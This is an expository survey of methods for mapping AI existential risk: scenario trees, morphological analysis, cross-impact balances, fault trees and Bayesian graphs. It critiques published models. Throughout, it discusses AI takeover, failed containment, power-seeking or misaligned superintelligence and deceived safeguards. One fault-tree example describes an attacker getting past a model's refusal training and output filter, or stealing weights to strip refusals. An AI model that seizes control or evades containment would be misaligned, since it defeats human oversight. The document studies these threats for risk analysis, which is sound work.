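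The split by intent is a true negation, so it covers every case. The list of possible killers is complete only if nothing else could intend to kill everyone, which is probably true but does not follow from logic. At the root, Critch and Tsimerman also deliberately leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, where nobody kills anyone, and they apologise in case the omission is a mistake.

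### The map of the doom debate

In 2026 Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, tried to build a tree that people with opposite views of AI could share. In *We made a map of the doom debate*, they required every part of the tree to be a mathematical statement, since people agree on little else. Users choose the event that worries them and a time horizon, such as an existential catastrophe within 30 years, and enter their own probabilities. The base tree is another ladder, with four splits and five leaves.

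| Question | Leaf if "no" |
|---|---|
| Does AI make the catastrophe more likely? | Not AI-driven |
| Does most of the danger come from a single AI? | Several AIs |
| Does that AI have an internal model of the danger? | No internal model |
| Does it expect the danger it is causing? | Danger not expected (if "yes", danger expected) |

They say an AI has an *internal model* when, roughly, it knows what it is doing. Their example of a dangerous system without one is a simple missile detector that a nuclear power has put in charge of retaliation.

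The first split causes the most trouble. Herrington and colleagues introduce it as a division between AI-caused and other catastrophes, but they define an AI-driven world as one in which AI raises the overall risk of catastrophe, after accounting for the other dangers it reduces. Suppose that without AI the risk over 30 years would be 5%. AI helps prevent wars and pandemics, which cuts the risk from everything else to 1%, but it adds a 2% risk of takeover. The total falls to 3%, so the world is not AI-driven, even though two thirds of the remaining risk comes from AI. If the takeover then happens, it falls under the "Not AI-driven" leaf despite being caused entirely by AI.

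The mismatch also occurs in reverse. If AI raises the total risk but an asteroid destroys civilisation, that outcome belongs on the AI-driven side. The leaves still cover every case without overlapping, but they sort worlds by how dangerous AI was, while most readers would take the labels to describe what caused the disaster.

Herrington and colleagues admit in a footnote that the term is hard to define and that they argued about it themselves. One fix is to split first on whether a catastrophe occurs, and then on whether it would have happened without AI. That would put the takeover and the asteroid where readers expect them. But users could no longer say separately how likely AI is to make the world more dangerous, which optimists and pessimists argue about.

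A second post in the series describes the branches on each level as both independent and mutually exclusive, but two branches with positive probability cannot be both. Events A and B are independent when P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), so learning whether one is true doesn't change the probability of the other. If they are mutually exclusive, P(A and B) = 0. Suppose a user gives the single-AI branch 60% and the several-AIs branch 40%. Independence would require a 24% chance that both are true, while exclusivity requires that chance to be zero. Learning that the danger comes from a single AI would therefore lower the probability of the several-AIs branch from 40% to zero.

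In the post, "independent" probably means only that the branches describe separate scenarios, but a user who took the word literally could get the wrong total. If two mutually exclusive branches each contribute 40 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, the total is 80%. The formula for two independent causes gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%.

The same post sets strict conditions for an internal model, including that the AI is accurately aware of the possible consequences of any action it might take. Its example of an AI that has such a model but does not expect the danger is one whose seemingly safe action sets off a chain of events it cannot predict. This AI fails the strict condition, so the case should go under "No internal model". Under the looser description, the AI has a model and has made a mistake. A user estimating the danger from AI mistakes has to choose one reading, or some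 of those mistakes will end up in the wrong leaf.

### A tree of endgames

Sean Herrington, who led that project, also drew up a larger tree in *Ranking the endgames of AI development*. It is meant to rank the conditions in which humanity might end up 100 to 200 years from now or later, so it has no single root outcome. He first listed every ending that seemed sensible to him. Then he wrote down what each ending assumes, arranged the assumptions as a tree, and checked whether the tree covered all possible worlds. This order works well because the first step produces endings that people can picture, and the second may expose endings nobody thought of.

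The result has eleven yes/no criteria and twelve outcomes, with artificial superintelligence shortened to ASI. From best to worst in his opinion, the outcomes are:

1. ASI eutopia, in which a few firms run aligned AI by values that society chooses, including concern for animals and perhaps for AI systems
2. Decentralised ASI
3. No ASI
4. Semi-aligned ASI, which benefits humans only
5. ASI aligned to its creators
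6. Misaligned AI without a takeover
7. AI takeover with good side effects for people
8. AI tyranny
9. Major catastrophe
10. Everyone dies
11. S-risk, in which people live on but would rather be dead
12. Hyper risk, in which AI is optimised for human suffering

Twelve is one more than eleven, but the match may be a coincidence, because Herrington merged some branches to make the diagram smaller. Under both answers to the takeover question, he combined the worlds where researchers have solved alignment with those where they have not. This does no harm when ranking outcomes, but someone who wanted to know whether solving alignment makes takeover less likely would need the separate branches.

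Several of his criteria have clear thresholds. "Kill everyone" means a population decline of more than 99.9% in the century after a takeover, and a major catastrophe is a disaster from which humanity has not regained its present level of technology 100 years later. These thresholds prevent many disputes, but they don't determine the order of the questions. If an AI system killed nearly everybody, the survivors would be very unlikely to regain today's technology within a century, so the event would also count as a major catastrophe. If the catastrophe question comes first, as it does in his list of criteria, "Everyone dies" could contain no cases. The catastrophe question needs an exception for takeovers to keep the two outcomes separate.

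Major catastrophe also differs from most of the other outcomes because it is an event rather than a lasting condition. A commenter pointed out that civilisation could, at least in theory, recover from it and go on to one of the other endings. Herrington replied that he meant a disaster that puts humanity back in the Middle Ages, and that many of his endgames are states that would dominate for centuries without being permanent. That is a fair reply if the question is what the next few centuries will be like. But if humanity took 150 years to recover from a nuclear war and then built a superintelligence that serves everyone, that future would belong both in ninth place, because of the war, and near the top, because of how it ended.

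He also allows one future to have several endings at once if several powers control the world and life is much better in some places than in others. Such a future fits more than one of the twelve outcomes, so the outcomes are no longer mutually exclusive and their probabilities could add up to more than 100%. He could keep the outcomes separate by adding one for mixed worlds, or by classifying the world according to how the average person lives, which is how he says he judges worlds anyway.

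### What the trees revealed and what they hid

Drawing a tree can uncover assumptions its makers did not know they had. Herrington and colleagues had not thought much about powerful, otherwise aligned AIs that make mistakes. While splitting the cases, they noticed they had been assuming that a dangerous AI must want to cause a catastrophe. Adding a branch for AIs that expect a catastrophe also created one for AIs that don't, so they had to consider what might belong there. They now consider such mistakes significantly more likely than they did. For readers who doubt that a very intelligent system could blunder so badly, they suggest imagining a chimpanzee who reasons that humans are too clever to cause climate change.

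Herrington likewise used the endgames tree to find several possible futures that he says he would otherwise have missed. These reports come from the people who built the trees, and nobody compared their results with those of people who had just made a list. But the benefit is plausible, because each split produces a branch that somebody has to explain, whereas a list doesn't show what is missing.

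Readers identified questions missing from the map. One commenter found nothing on whether takeoff (the rise from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable) would be fast or slow, whether today's alignment techniques would keep working, or whether governments would start to take the danger seriously. Another cared most about a treaty banning advanced AI and about how hard alignment is, and thought the map's last two splits were irrelevant to forecasting. A co-author of the map replied that those splits were needed because the term "AI" also covers old-fashioned systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue. On takeoff speed, the reply was that users can change the map's time horizon, but that doesn't address the objection, since a takeoff that starts in 20 years could be either fast or slow.

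The tree still covers every case despite the missing subjects. Futures with and without a treaty, for example, are spread over all five leaves. But a user with strong views about treaties has nowhere to enter them, and has to work out privately how a treaty would affect every number. Asking all three of the first commenter's questions at every leaf would give 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 40 leaves, and that commenter conceded that too many questions would make the map unwieldy. It would be reasonable to add the one or two questions that change people's estimates most, and to drop the split on internal models for users who only care about superintelligence.

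One participant in the project objected to the whole approach in *are we locked into p doom*, which describes a shared version of the tree with the root "Dangerous AI occurs". The branch on the AI system's capabilities had about a dozen nodes, while the branch on the outside world had only two: human policy that favours development and a sustained capacity to develop AI. Both arguably already hold, so assigning them probabilities was of little use. The team had described the possible attacker in detail but said almost nothing about what might make a civilisation easy or hard to destroy.

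The participant also sorted the nodes by the kind of claim they make. "Nuclear weapons exist" is an empirical claim, which anyone can check. "AI capability will exceed human level within a decade" is a forecast, and people can estimate its probability. The third kind is a definitional claim, and the participant's example is "sufficiently capable AI will develop instrumental goals", meaning goals that are useful for reaching other goals. If "sufficiently capable" just means capable enough to develop such goals, the claim is true by definition and a probability for it is meaningless. Checking a tree for such claims is a good step before asking anyone for probabilities. Naming a particular level of capability would turn the example into an ordinary forecast, so a better definition often fixes the problem.

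The participant's own tree starts with the environment. It has three conditions:

- Dangerous conditions in the world are open to change.
- AI systems can optimise strongly enough to change them.
- The conditions get worse faster than society can correct them, which the participant calls *lock-in*.

The probability of doom is the product of the probabilities of the three conditions, but the second probability must be estimated assuming the first condition holds, and the third assuming the first two hold. The tree treats a misaligned superintelligence, a terrorist using a chatbot and thousands of interacting trading bots alike, because it considers only whether they make things worse faster than people can respond.

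The new root covers the environment better, but it doesn't distinguish temporary losses from permanent ones. The participant first included a point beyond which the damage would be irreversible, then removed it because people could dispute any particular threshold. Without it, lock-in only requires that things are getting worse faster than they can be corrected at a given moment. During a financial panic, this can be true for a month before governments catch up. That month would meet the definition of lock-in, but nobody would call it doom. An analyst who uses this tree should specify how long the worsening has to outpace the correction. People could dispute that threshold too, but the root needs one if it is supposed to mean a permanent loss.

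### What "not X" covers and what it describes

*The AI risk repository* (2024) reports that many existing classifications of AI risks put comprehensive coverage ahead of mutual exclusivity, while others are simpler but leave risks out. Splitting by negation, into "X" and "not X", covers every case without overlap, but the "not X" leaf groups all the other cases together without describing them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has the simplest possible example. It takes a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, C, and a set of existential outcomes, E, and divides the risk in two:

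P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

The equation is true for any C. The paper discusses several routes to disaster, which it calls illustrative rather than exhaustive, but it barely describes the second term, giving gradual and permanent disempowerment as one example. Anyone estimating that term first has to decide what else it might include.

A misleading name can make the problem worse. Herrington defines centralised AI as superintelligence controlled by at most ten companies. He labels one of the outcomes on the other side of that split "Decentralised ASI", and pictures it as many groups each having a superintelligence. Suppose a single government agency controls the only superintelligence and runs it for the benefit of the public. No company controls it, so on a literal reading it falls under "Decentralised ASI". The tree covers this case, but under a name that describes the opposite.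 "Not controlled by ten or fewer companies" would have been a clumsier but more accurate label.

An analyst can make such a leaf more useful by describing ways in which the negation could come true. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, does this for an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. For the second premise to fail, powerful systems must exist and humanity must survive them. The paper considers two ways this could happen: either the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity, or people reliably detect and disable the systems whose goal is to destroy it. People can picture these futures, estimate how likely they are and work towards them. The leaf still needs a residual branch, because a system might have the goal of destroying humanity, escape detection and then fail.

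## Enumerating combinations of conditions and reducing them to a few scenarios

A scenario tree that splits every branch on every question soon becomes unwieldy. In *morphological analysis*, the analyst starts with this full set, listing every combination of values across her dimensions, then removes those that contradict themselves and writes up a few of the rest. The Centre for Future Generations did roughly this when it reduced 512 combinations to five scenarios.

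### The procedure on a small example

An analyst studying AI in 2035 might choose four dimensions and list each one's possible values, so that every future has exactly one value per dimension.

| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress | Stalls; steady; accelerates |
| Lead | One developer is at least a year ahead; nobody is |
| Weights of the best model | Secret; published |
| Binding international agreement on AI | Yes; no |

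Multiplying the number of values for each condition gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. She now has an enumerated scenario tree with 24 leaves that covers every future.

She then asks whether each pair of values could occur together. Values from the same dimension exclude each other, so she only compares values from different dimensions, which gives 30 pairs. That is more work than reading the 24 combinations, but as dimensions are added, the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of pairs. Ten dimensions with three values each have 59,049 combinations and only 405 pairs.

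Suppose she rules out two pairs of conditions. She thinks nobody can stay a year ahead after publishing the weights, because rivals would copy the model. This pair occurs in six combinations (three paces, with or without an agreement), so 18 remain. She also thinks nobody can stay a year ahead if progress stalls, because the others would catch up. That pair occurs in four combinations, but she has already removed the two with published weights, so 16 remain.

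Checking pairs of conditions does not catch every contradiction. A government might be able to afford any two of three huge projects but not all three, and a combination containing all three would still pass the check. Keeping an impossible combination does little harm, because no possible future is lost.

Sixteen scenarios are still too many for a workshop, so she groups similar combinations or selects a few, and writes a story for each.

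Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) document the whole procedure unusually well in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*. They developed scenarios for the next 1,000 years to help astronomers decide what signs of technology to look for on other planets. One table described society by its economy (scarcity or not), its politics (rule by one, few, all or none) and its social structure (hierarchical or distributed). This gave 16 possible combinations and 20 pairs of conditions. They scored each pair's consistency from 0 to 3 and rejected eight pairs with scores below 2, which left three of the 16 combinations.

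A second table described technology on five dimensions, with 360 possible combinations and 113 pairs of values. For this table, the researchers kept only the pairs with the top score. They rejected 50 pairs, which left 11 combinations. After merging similar combinations and combining the two tables, they had ten scenarios. The language model Claude drafted arguments for and against each pair, but it made mistakes, and the researchers made the final judgements themselves.

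The number of combinations that remain depends heavily on the cut-off. A pair with a score of 2 passed in the society table but would have failed in the technology table, where Haqq-Misra and colleagues say they used a stricter standard. One attraction of the method is that readers can see such choices and redo them.

### One dimension at a time

Hua and Belfield faced the same problem of numbers when they studied whether EU competition law would remain enforceable as AI develops. Convergence Analysis, a group that works on AI scenario planning, describes their five variables: the key inputs to AI progress, the speed of development, the capability of the systems, the number of leading actors, and the nature of those actors and their relationship. The last has six values, covering whether the actors are companies or states and whether they compete or cooperate. The others have three values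 each, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations. (A version on Verfassungsblog, a blog about constitutional law, has six variables.)

Hua and Belfield assessed competition law against each variable separately, so they had to consider 18 values instead of 486 combinations. This approach misses interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on another. In the invented example below, each number is a score from 0 to 10 for how well competition law works.

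| | Several leading companies | One leading company |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 6 | 8 |
| Fast progress | 6 | 0 |

An analyst who changes one condition at a time can miss a failure that requires two changes. Suppose she starts from slow progress and several companies. Faster progress alone makes no difference, because the companies keep one another in check. A single leader alone makes the law work slightly better, because the authority has only one company to watch. She concludes that neither change is a threat. But if both happen, the leader has an unassailable position before the first court case ends, and the law fails completely.

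Convergence Analysis gives an example closer to existential risk. Someone might prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, and easy alignment to hard alignment. But if alignment is easy, AGI in five years might be better, and considering timing and alignment difficulty separately would not show this.

As a compromise between 18 assessments and 486, a small team could assess all 126 pairs of values for Hua and Belfield's variables in a few days. This would catch interactions between two variables, such as the one in the table, but not those that require three.

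### Fourteen dimensions and a survey

The most ambitious use of morphological analysis on AI risk is by Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*. They divided the subject into 14 dimensions in three groups:

- *Technology*: capability, speed of transition, diffusion (how widely systems spread), timeline, accelerant (what speeds progress up), and paradigm (the kind of AI that gets there)
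- *Society and risk*: race dynamics, dominant risk, and technical safety risk
- *Control*: safety techniques, leading actor, region, international governance, and corporate governance

They report 47 values and 15,116,544 combinations.

No group of experts could check 15 million combinations, so Kilian and colleagues surveyed people about how likely each individual condition was to occur and what impact it would have on society and security if it did. They recruited from AI companies, universities, defence and intelligence, alignment forums and conferences on existential risk, and received 79 surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact. They attribute the difference to the difficulty many experts had in answering the impact questions confidently. Participants also rated their own expertise, and answers varied much more among those with only basic knowledge.

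Fast takeoff had the highest average impact rating, 88 out of 100, followed by an AI arms race at 86 and power-seeking AI at 84. The highest likelihood rating was 78, for advanced AI arriving first in the US, Western Europe or a close ally. Fast takeoff got 45 for likelihood.

Kilian and colleagues then paired the values and, for each pair, averaged the two impact ratings and the two likelihood ratings. They sorted the pairs into four groups with k-means, an algorithm that divides data points into a chosen number of groups so that each point is close to its group's average. They then matched values to each group and wrote a scenario for it.

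| Scenario | Course of AI progress | Where and by whom | Arrival of advanced AI | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Slow, with low capability | Open networks of innovators in the US or EU | After about 2062 | Misuse, especially cyber-attacks |
| Accelerating Change | Rapid and competitive, with no sudden jump | Powerful technology companies, centred in the West | About 2042 to 2062 | Change too fast for institutions |
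| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Many limited systems become capable by interacting | Spread across networks, originating in the West | About 2042 to 2062 | Misaligned goals in a system nobody controls |
| Emergence | Sudden jump during an arms race | A closed programme in an Asian state | Before about 2042 | Power-seeking AI |

They judge Emergence the least likely of the four and the most consequential.

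### Checking the counts

Kilian and colleagues list 46 values, not 47, and their total of 15,116,544 combinations is correct for the values listed. Four dimensions have four values and ten have three, which gives 4 × 4 + 10 × 3 = 46 values and 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. A 47th value in one of the three-valued dimensions would have raised the total to 20,155,392. The figure of 47 looks like a miscount, and it affects nothing else.

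Kilian and colleagues say that 1,120 pairs of values remained after they removed redundant and inconsistent ones, but the 46 values in the fourteen dimensions make only 981 pairs across dimensions before any are removed. The appendix also lists three superintelligence scenarios, and similar labels appear in one of the network results. Treating those scenarios as a fifteenth dimension would give 1,119 pairs, so they may account for all but one of the extra pairs. Either way, the consistency check seems to have removed little besides pairs of a value with itself or with another value of the same dimension.

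A stricter check would have found contradictions. By definition, "misuse" as the dominant risk means that alignment is under control, while "goal alignment" as the technical safety risk means that alignment remains a problem people cannot solve. The two occur together in one ninth of all combinations, or 1,679,616 of them. The other two technical risks also assume serious alignment problems, so the technical risk dimension needs a fourth value for futures in which no such problems remain.

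Kilian and colleagues counted 15 million possible futures, each a combination of 14 values, but they clustered pairs of values rather than full combinations. Nobody assessed whether any full combination was internally consistent, so the method did not narrow 15 million futures down to four.

### What the clusters represent

Each pair's rating is the average of its two conditions' ratings, not the probability that both occur. AGI has a likelihood rating of 51% and a competitive takeoff 55%, so the pair gets 53%. But the probability of both occurring can't exceed the probability of either one, so it is at most 51%. It would be 28% if the conditions were independent, and it could be as low as 6%. Averaging the two ratings doesn't help determine which of these figures is right.

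The ratings for single values are not ordinary probabilities either, because the likelihoods of the three timelines (42%, 66% and 43%) add up to 151%. The timelines overlap, since a system that arrived in 2037 would count as both "less than 20 years" and "20 to 40 years". Participants also rated each condition separately and had no reason to make their ratings add up to 100%.

Convergence Analysis notes that the clusters summarise expert forecasts, so they predict the future only as well as those experts do. This slightly overstates their predictive value, because the experts never forecast the combinations. A cluster is a set of conditions that got similar ratings. The share of pairs that fall into it doesn't measure how often anything happens in the world, and would change if someone split one value into two.

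Kilian and colleagues also chose the number of scenarios, four. When they used a different algorithm to group conditions by their correlations, they found two groups, one with slower, more distributed progress and one with fast, centralised progress. The correlations help show how people think. For example, people who expect a fast takeoff tend to doubt that advanced AI is more than 40 years away. But a correlation between opinions does not show that one condition makes the other more likely.

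A planner can still use the four scenarios as prompts, provided she doesn't assign each a 25% probability. The survey covered far more conditions than a workshop could, and Kilian and colleagues say they did not aim to predict a particular path.

### Cross-impact balances

Two conditions can be logically compatible even if one makes the other less likely. *Cross-impact balances*, a method developed by Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, takes this into account. The analyst scores how strongly each value promotes or hinders each value of the other dimensions, often from −3 to +3, instead of asking whether two values can coexist. The influence can differ by direction. For example, an arms race may make a treaty much less likely, while a treaty only slightly dampens the race.

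She then tests each combination by adding up the scores. A combination passes only if its value in every dimension has the highest total or ties for it. One combination in the small example has accelerating progress, nobody far ahead, secret weights and no binding agreement. If acceleration alarms governments and adds 2 to "agreement", close rivalry subtracts 1, and secrecy has no effect, the total for "agreement" is +1. If the scores for "no agreement" are the reverse, its total is −1, and the combination fails because its other conditions favour an agreement.

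This method keeps only futures in which the conditions support one another, so it is stricter than checking for contradictions. It also excludes more futures that could happen, since governments sometimes fail to sign agreements that circumstances favour. These exclusions are a concern when analysing catastrophic risk, because an unstable combination of conditions can do permanent damage even if it is brief. Neither method shows the order of events, and analysts who need to trace causes in detail use causal graphs instead.

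### Choosing scenarios because they differ

A planner who can develop only a few scenarios usually wants them to be as different as possible. She could choose a set in which every pair differs on at least three dimensions. This prevents near-duplicates, but the result depends on which dimensions she uses. If three are about technology and one is about politics, the scenarios will differ mostly in their technology.

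*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, October 2026) automates the choice of scenarios. Its program generates sequences of events and compares only the final values of a few *drivers*, the variables the analyst cares about. Sequences that end with the same driver values count as one scenario, however differently they get there. The diversity of a set of scenarios is the number of different endings it contains, and the program finds one sequence for each ending it can reach within a fixed number of events.

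They illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's position in 1972. The drivers are whether the oil cartel holds together and whether there is a regional war, so there are four possible endings. The program leaves out the ending the company already expects, a united cartel at peace. With three events, it finds a war that leads to an embargo and a split cartel followed by economic growth. The remaining ending, a split cartel during a war, requires a fourth event.

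Abdelwahed and colleagues then tried the program on six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021. The drivers were whether each of the 15 pairs of countries was at war, which allows 32,768 endings. With up to five events, the program returned eight scenarios. Five pairs went to war across the eight scenarios, and three of them did fight by the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. Iran and Ukraine did not, nor did Russia and the United States, nor did any of the ten other pairs.

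This is less impressive than it sounds, because the starting data already marked seven pairs as hostile or tense, and all three wars came from those seven. Five pairs picked at random from the full set would include all three wars only about 2% of the time, but five picked at random from those seven would include them 29% of the time. Abdelwahed and colleagues also built the model after the wars, when they knew which countries were interesting, and they present the comparison as an illustration rather than a separate test.

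The set of five-event scenarios also left out a combination that occurred in June 2025, when Iran and the United States fought while the war in Ukraine was under way. Allowing seven events added that combination and two other endings.

The results for four shipping routes were similar, with three scenarios for each route. The Suez set included the blockage of March 2021, which Abdelwahed and colleagues had used to calibrate their thresholds, and the diversion of ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023. It missed the halts at European factories in January 2024 because a halt required too many events. For Panama, the program's output included the diversion of ships, but with a blocked canal as the cause instead of drought. It also left out the actual response, moving cargo by rail, because the model had no railway.

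The team could start from a standard list of event types for the wars, but had to assemble their own for shipping. An analyst who wanted to use the program on AI takeover would probably also have to assemble a list, and so decide in advance what an AI system might do.

### Where coverage is lost

A full table of combinations covers every future if the values in each dimension cover every possibility, but it may not distinguish the futures that matter. Kilian and colleagues do not include whether a catastrophe happens among their 14 dimensions, so a future in which people recover from a failure and one in which they die out can share all 14 values. Anyone who wants the probability of catastrophe has to add it as a yes-or-no dimension, which doubles the table to more than 30 million combinations.

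An analyst can also remove futures before drawing the table. Haqq-Misra and colleagues exclude human extinction at the start because they are interested in technology that exists alongside people. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a table about existential risk has to include extinction.

If two dimensions have m and n values, ruling out one pair of values removes 1/(m × n) of all combinations. In the small example, the analyst wrongly removed a quarter of the table because she thought a developer could not publish its weights and stay a year ahead. A developer could do both if it owned most of the computers needed to run the model. The Centre for Future Generations made a similar mistake when its filter removed futures with a large Chinese lead and no multilateral agreement.

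Rejecting pairs of conditions removes several kinds of future from the tables of Haqq-Misra and colleagues. "Rule by none" is rejected in every combination, though people lived without any organised global politics for most of history. None of the 11 surviving technology combinations includes centrally planned technology that stays in one place, such as Earth. None includes technology that works only at scales above a micrometre, as might happen if a collapse ended the manufacture of computer chips. Some of these exclusions may be right for a period of 1,000 years. Readers can judge these exclusions by checking the rejected pairs before they read the finished scenarios.

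If the analyst sorts all 16 remaining combinations into four groups, the groups still cover every combination. She loses coverage when she writes one story per group and treats those stories as the only possibilities. Kilian and colleagues say their four scenarios "span the universe of plausible futures", but the only one with a fast takeoff, Emergence, is set in Asia. Participants thought advanced AI was more likely to arrive in the West. However, Asia has the highest impact rating of the three regions, and Emergence combines the values with the highest impact ratings in most of its dimensions, including takeoff, timeline and race dynamics. The four scenarios therefore leave out a fast takeoff at an American company, one of the most discussed scenarios in the field.

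An analyst can keep her table exhaustive by marking each rejected pair as impossible or merely unlikely. She can then drop combinations that contain an impossible pair and put the other rejected combinations in a residual branch with its own probability, even a small one. In the small example, neither rejected pair is strictly impossible, so all eight discarded combinations belong in the residual branch.

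## Representing causes that combine, feed back or build up slowly

A scenario tree gives each future exactly one place, so its probabilities sum to one. This causes problems when an analyst splits a catastrophe by cause. The airport outbreak in the Take-off scenario had several causes, but a tree can put it under only one of them. Causes can also share a deeper cause or reinforce each other. For example, a race can lead companies to skip safety tests, and their early releases can make rivals race harder. Some harm may also build up over decades without any event that an analyst could draw as a branch.

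Engineers have long had diagrams for joint and shared causes. Feedback and slow build-up are harder to diagram, and people who model AI risk disagree about how to represent them.

### AND gates, OR gates and shared causes

Engineers call the failure at the top of a fault tree the *top event*, and the AND and OR connectors below it *gates*.

Suppose an attacker wants a company's AI model to help him design a pathogen. The company has trained the model to refuse and runs a separate filter on its answers. The attacker succeeds if the model fails to refuse and the filter misses the answer. He also succeeds if he steals the model's weights, because he can then run a copy without the filter and train the refusals away. The top event, the attacker's success, is therefore an OR gate whose inputs are the theft and an AND gate over the two safeguard failures.

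A *minimal cut set* is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, but would not if any one were removed. This tree's minimal cut sets are {refusal fails, filter fails} and {theft}. Finding them does not require probabilities. A cut set with a single event, such as theft, shows a weak point that no other safeguard covers.

Now add numbers. If the refusal and the filter each fail on 10% of attempts, independently of each other, both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attempts. But suppose that 5% of attempts use a disguise that defeats both safeguards, perhaps because the company trained them on the same examples. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall, so on the other 95% of attempts each fails with a probability q, where 0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10. That makes q about 5.3%. Both safeguards then fail on 0.05 + 0.95q² of attempts, which is also about 5.3%. (The two figures match only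 because of the numbers chosen.)

| | Both safeguards fail | Attacker succeeds, with a 2% chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safeguards | 1% | 3.0% |
| Shared cause on 5% of attempts | 5.3% | 7.2% |

Testing each safeguard separately would show a 10% failure rate in both rows, so the company could easily believe it was in the first row when it was in the second. It would then have the wrong priorities. If the safeguards are independent, preventing theft removes about two thirds of the risk. With the shared cause, preventing theft only reduces the risk from 7.2% to 5.3%, while eliminating the disguise reduces it to 2.3%.

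A fault tree can include the shared cause as a basic event under both safeguards. The disguise then becomes a minimal cut set of its own. An enumerated tree can also account for the shared cause if its second split uses the filter's conditional probability of failure once the refusal has failed, which is 53% rather than 10%. In either case, the analyst must first identify the shared cause.

Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk assume their parameters are independent, and that this is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at helping the malware evade detection. Checking for such links is laborious because the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five parameters to 45 for ten.

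### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, which a journal published in 2017, drew a fault tree for a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence. An AND gate at the top joins two conditions. The superintelligence gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term for an advantage big enough to allow complete world domination, and it then acts unsafely. Each condition requires three others, so six things must all be true:

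- AI that improves itself can in fact reach superintelligence.
- People build a *seed AI*, which is able to start this process.
- Containment fails.
- People's attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on its unsafe goals.

Preventing any one of the six prevents this kind of catastrophe, so the diagram is useful without numbers. Barrett and Baum give none because they thought most of the parameters were too uncertain to quantify without much more research.

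Below this level, the tree shows seven ways a seed AI can arise. One is whole brain emulation, which takes three steps (scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital model, and running it). Three of the other six are catch-alls for designs that nobody has named yet. The top of the tree has no similar branch for a catastrophe without a superintelligence, because Barrett and Baum deliberately restricted the model to catastrophes that involve one.

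They also divide failures to make the AI's goals safe by which of three approaches people took, which of five ways it failed, and whether it failed before or during the takeoff, which gives 30 end points. The ways to fail include a mistaken theory, a coding error and sabotage by a rival team.

Barrett and Baum's model includes a gate whose type they couldn't determine. It combines four safety measures that developers might build in before the takeoff: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction during the takeoff, and a catch-all for anything else. If any one measure is enough to keep the AI safe, the gate is an AND gate, because all four must fail before the AI's goals become unsafe. If the AI needs all four, it is an OR gate, because a single failure is enough. They labelled the gate "AND/OR?" and suggested assigning a probability to each possibility. If each measure independently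 fails 10% of the time, the AI's goals become unsafe 0.01% of the time with an AND gate and 34% of the time with an OR gate. Finding out which gate is right would therefore matter far more than refining the 10% estimate.

Another gate seems to be wrong. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on the takeoff fail *or* if people fail to contain the resulting superintelligence, but in the next sentence they describe the same failure as a takeoff *and* a failure to contain the result. The second version fits their definitions better, since a superintelligence that people have contained has no decisive strategic advantage. If each barrier independently fails 10% of the time, the probability that containment fails is 19% with an OR gate and 1% with an AND gate, so anyone putting numbers on this model would first need to settle which gate is right.

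Barrett and Baum combine the fault tree with an *influence diagram*, in which arrows show how a decision affects events. For instance, arrows run from review boards for risky research to every type of seed AI project and to the event that developers use no containment. A secret project that avoids the boards therefore makes two of the six conditions more likely. Multiplying separate estimates for those conditions would leave out this shared cause.

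### What a graph gains and costs

A fault tree has to repeat a cause that matters in several places, while a graph can show it once, with several arrows leading from it. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a large graph of this kind, built from a literature review and discussions with experts. The graph extends an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main disagreements about AI risk, and its software version can take probability estimates.

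The graph starts with analogies and general beliefs about intelligence. It then covers the paths to high-level machine intelligence (roughly, AI that can do almost all the mental work people do), how quickly capabilities might rise after that, and whether training might produce systems that pursue goals of their own. It also covers the effects of safety research. An arrow from one item to another means that information about the first should change the estimate for the second, so the first doesn't necessarily cause the second.

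The outputs are several ways to fail, which a post from the project, *modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence*, sets out in detail. In one, a project gains a decisive strategic advantage and either its AI or the people who run it are badly misaligned with humanity. The other three happen without anyone gaining such an advantage:

- *Slow-rolling catastrophe*: many AI systems pursue imperfect substitutes for what people want, and civilisation goes irreversibly off course.
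- *Correlated automation failure*: many misaligned systems seek influence and together take power from people.
- *Extreme Moloch*: AI gives people and groups more of what each of them wants, but competition between them destroys most of what is valuable.

The speed of progress illustrates the graph's advantage over a tree. Faster progress leaves less time to correct a misaligned system and widens the leader's advantage. Suppose that fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that misalignment and a decisive advantage each have a probability of 80% under fast progress and 20% under slow progress. Each then has a probability of 50% overall. If the two are otherwise independent, the probability of both is 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 34%, rather than the 25% obtained by multiplying their overall probabilities. A graph with arrows from the speed of progress to both outcomes gives the 34% figure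 automatically.

One drawback is that these graphs need a lot of information. In a *Bayesian network*, the usual form of such a graph, each item has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the items that point to it. With three yes/no items pointing to it, the table has eight rows, and with ten it has 1,024. Nobody has data for most of those rows for an AI catastrophe.

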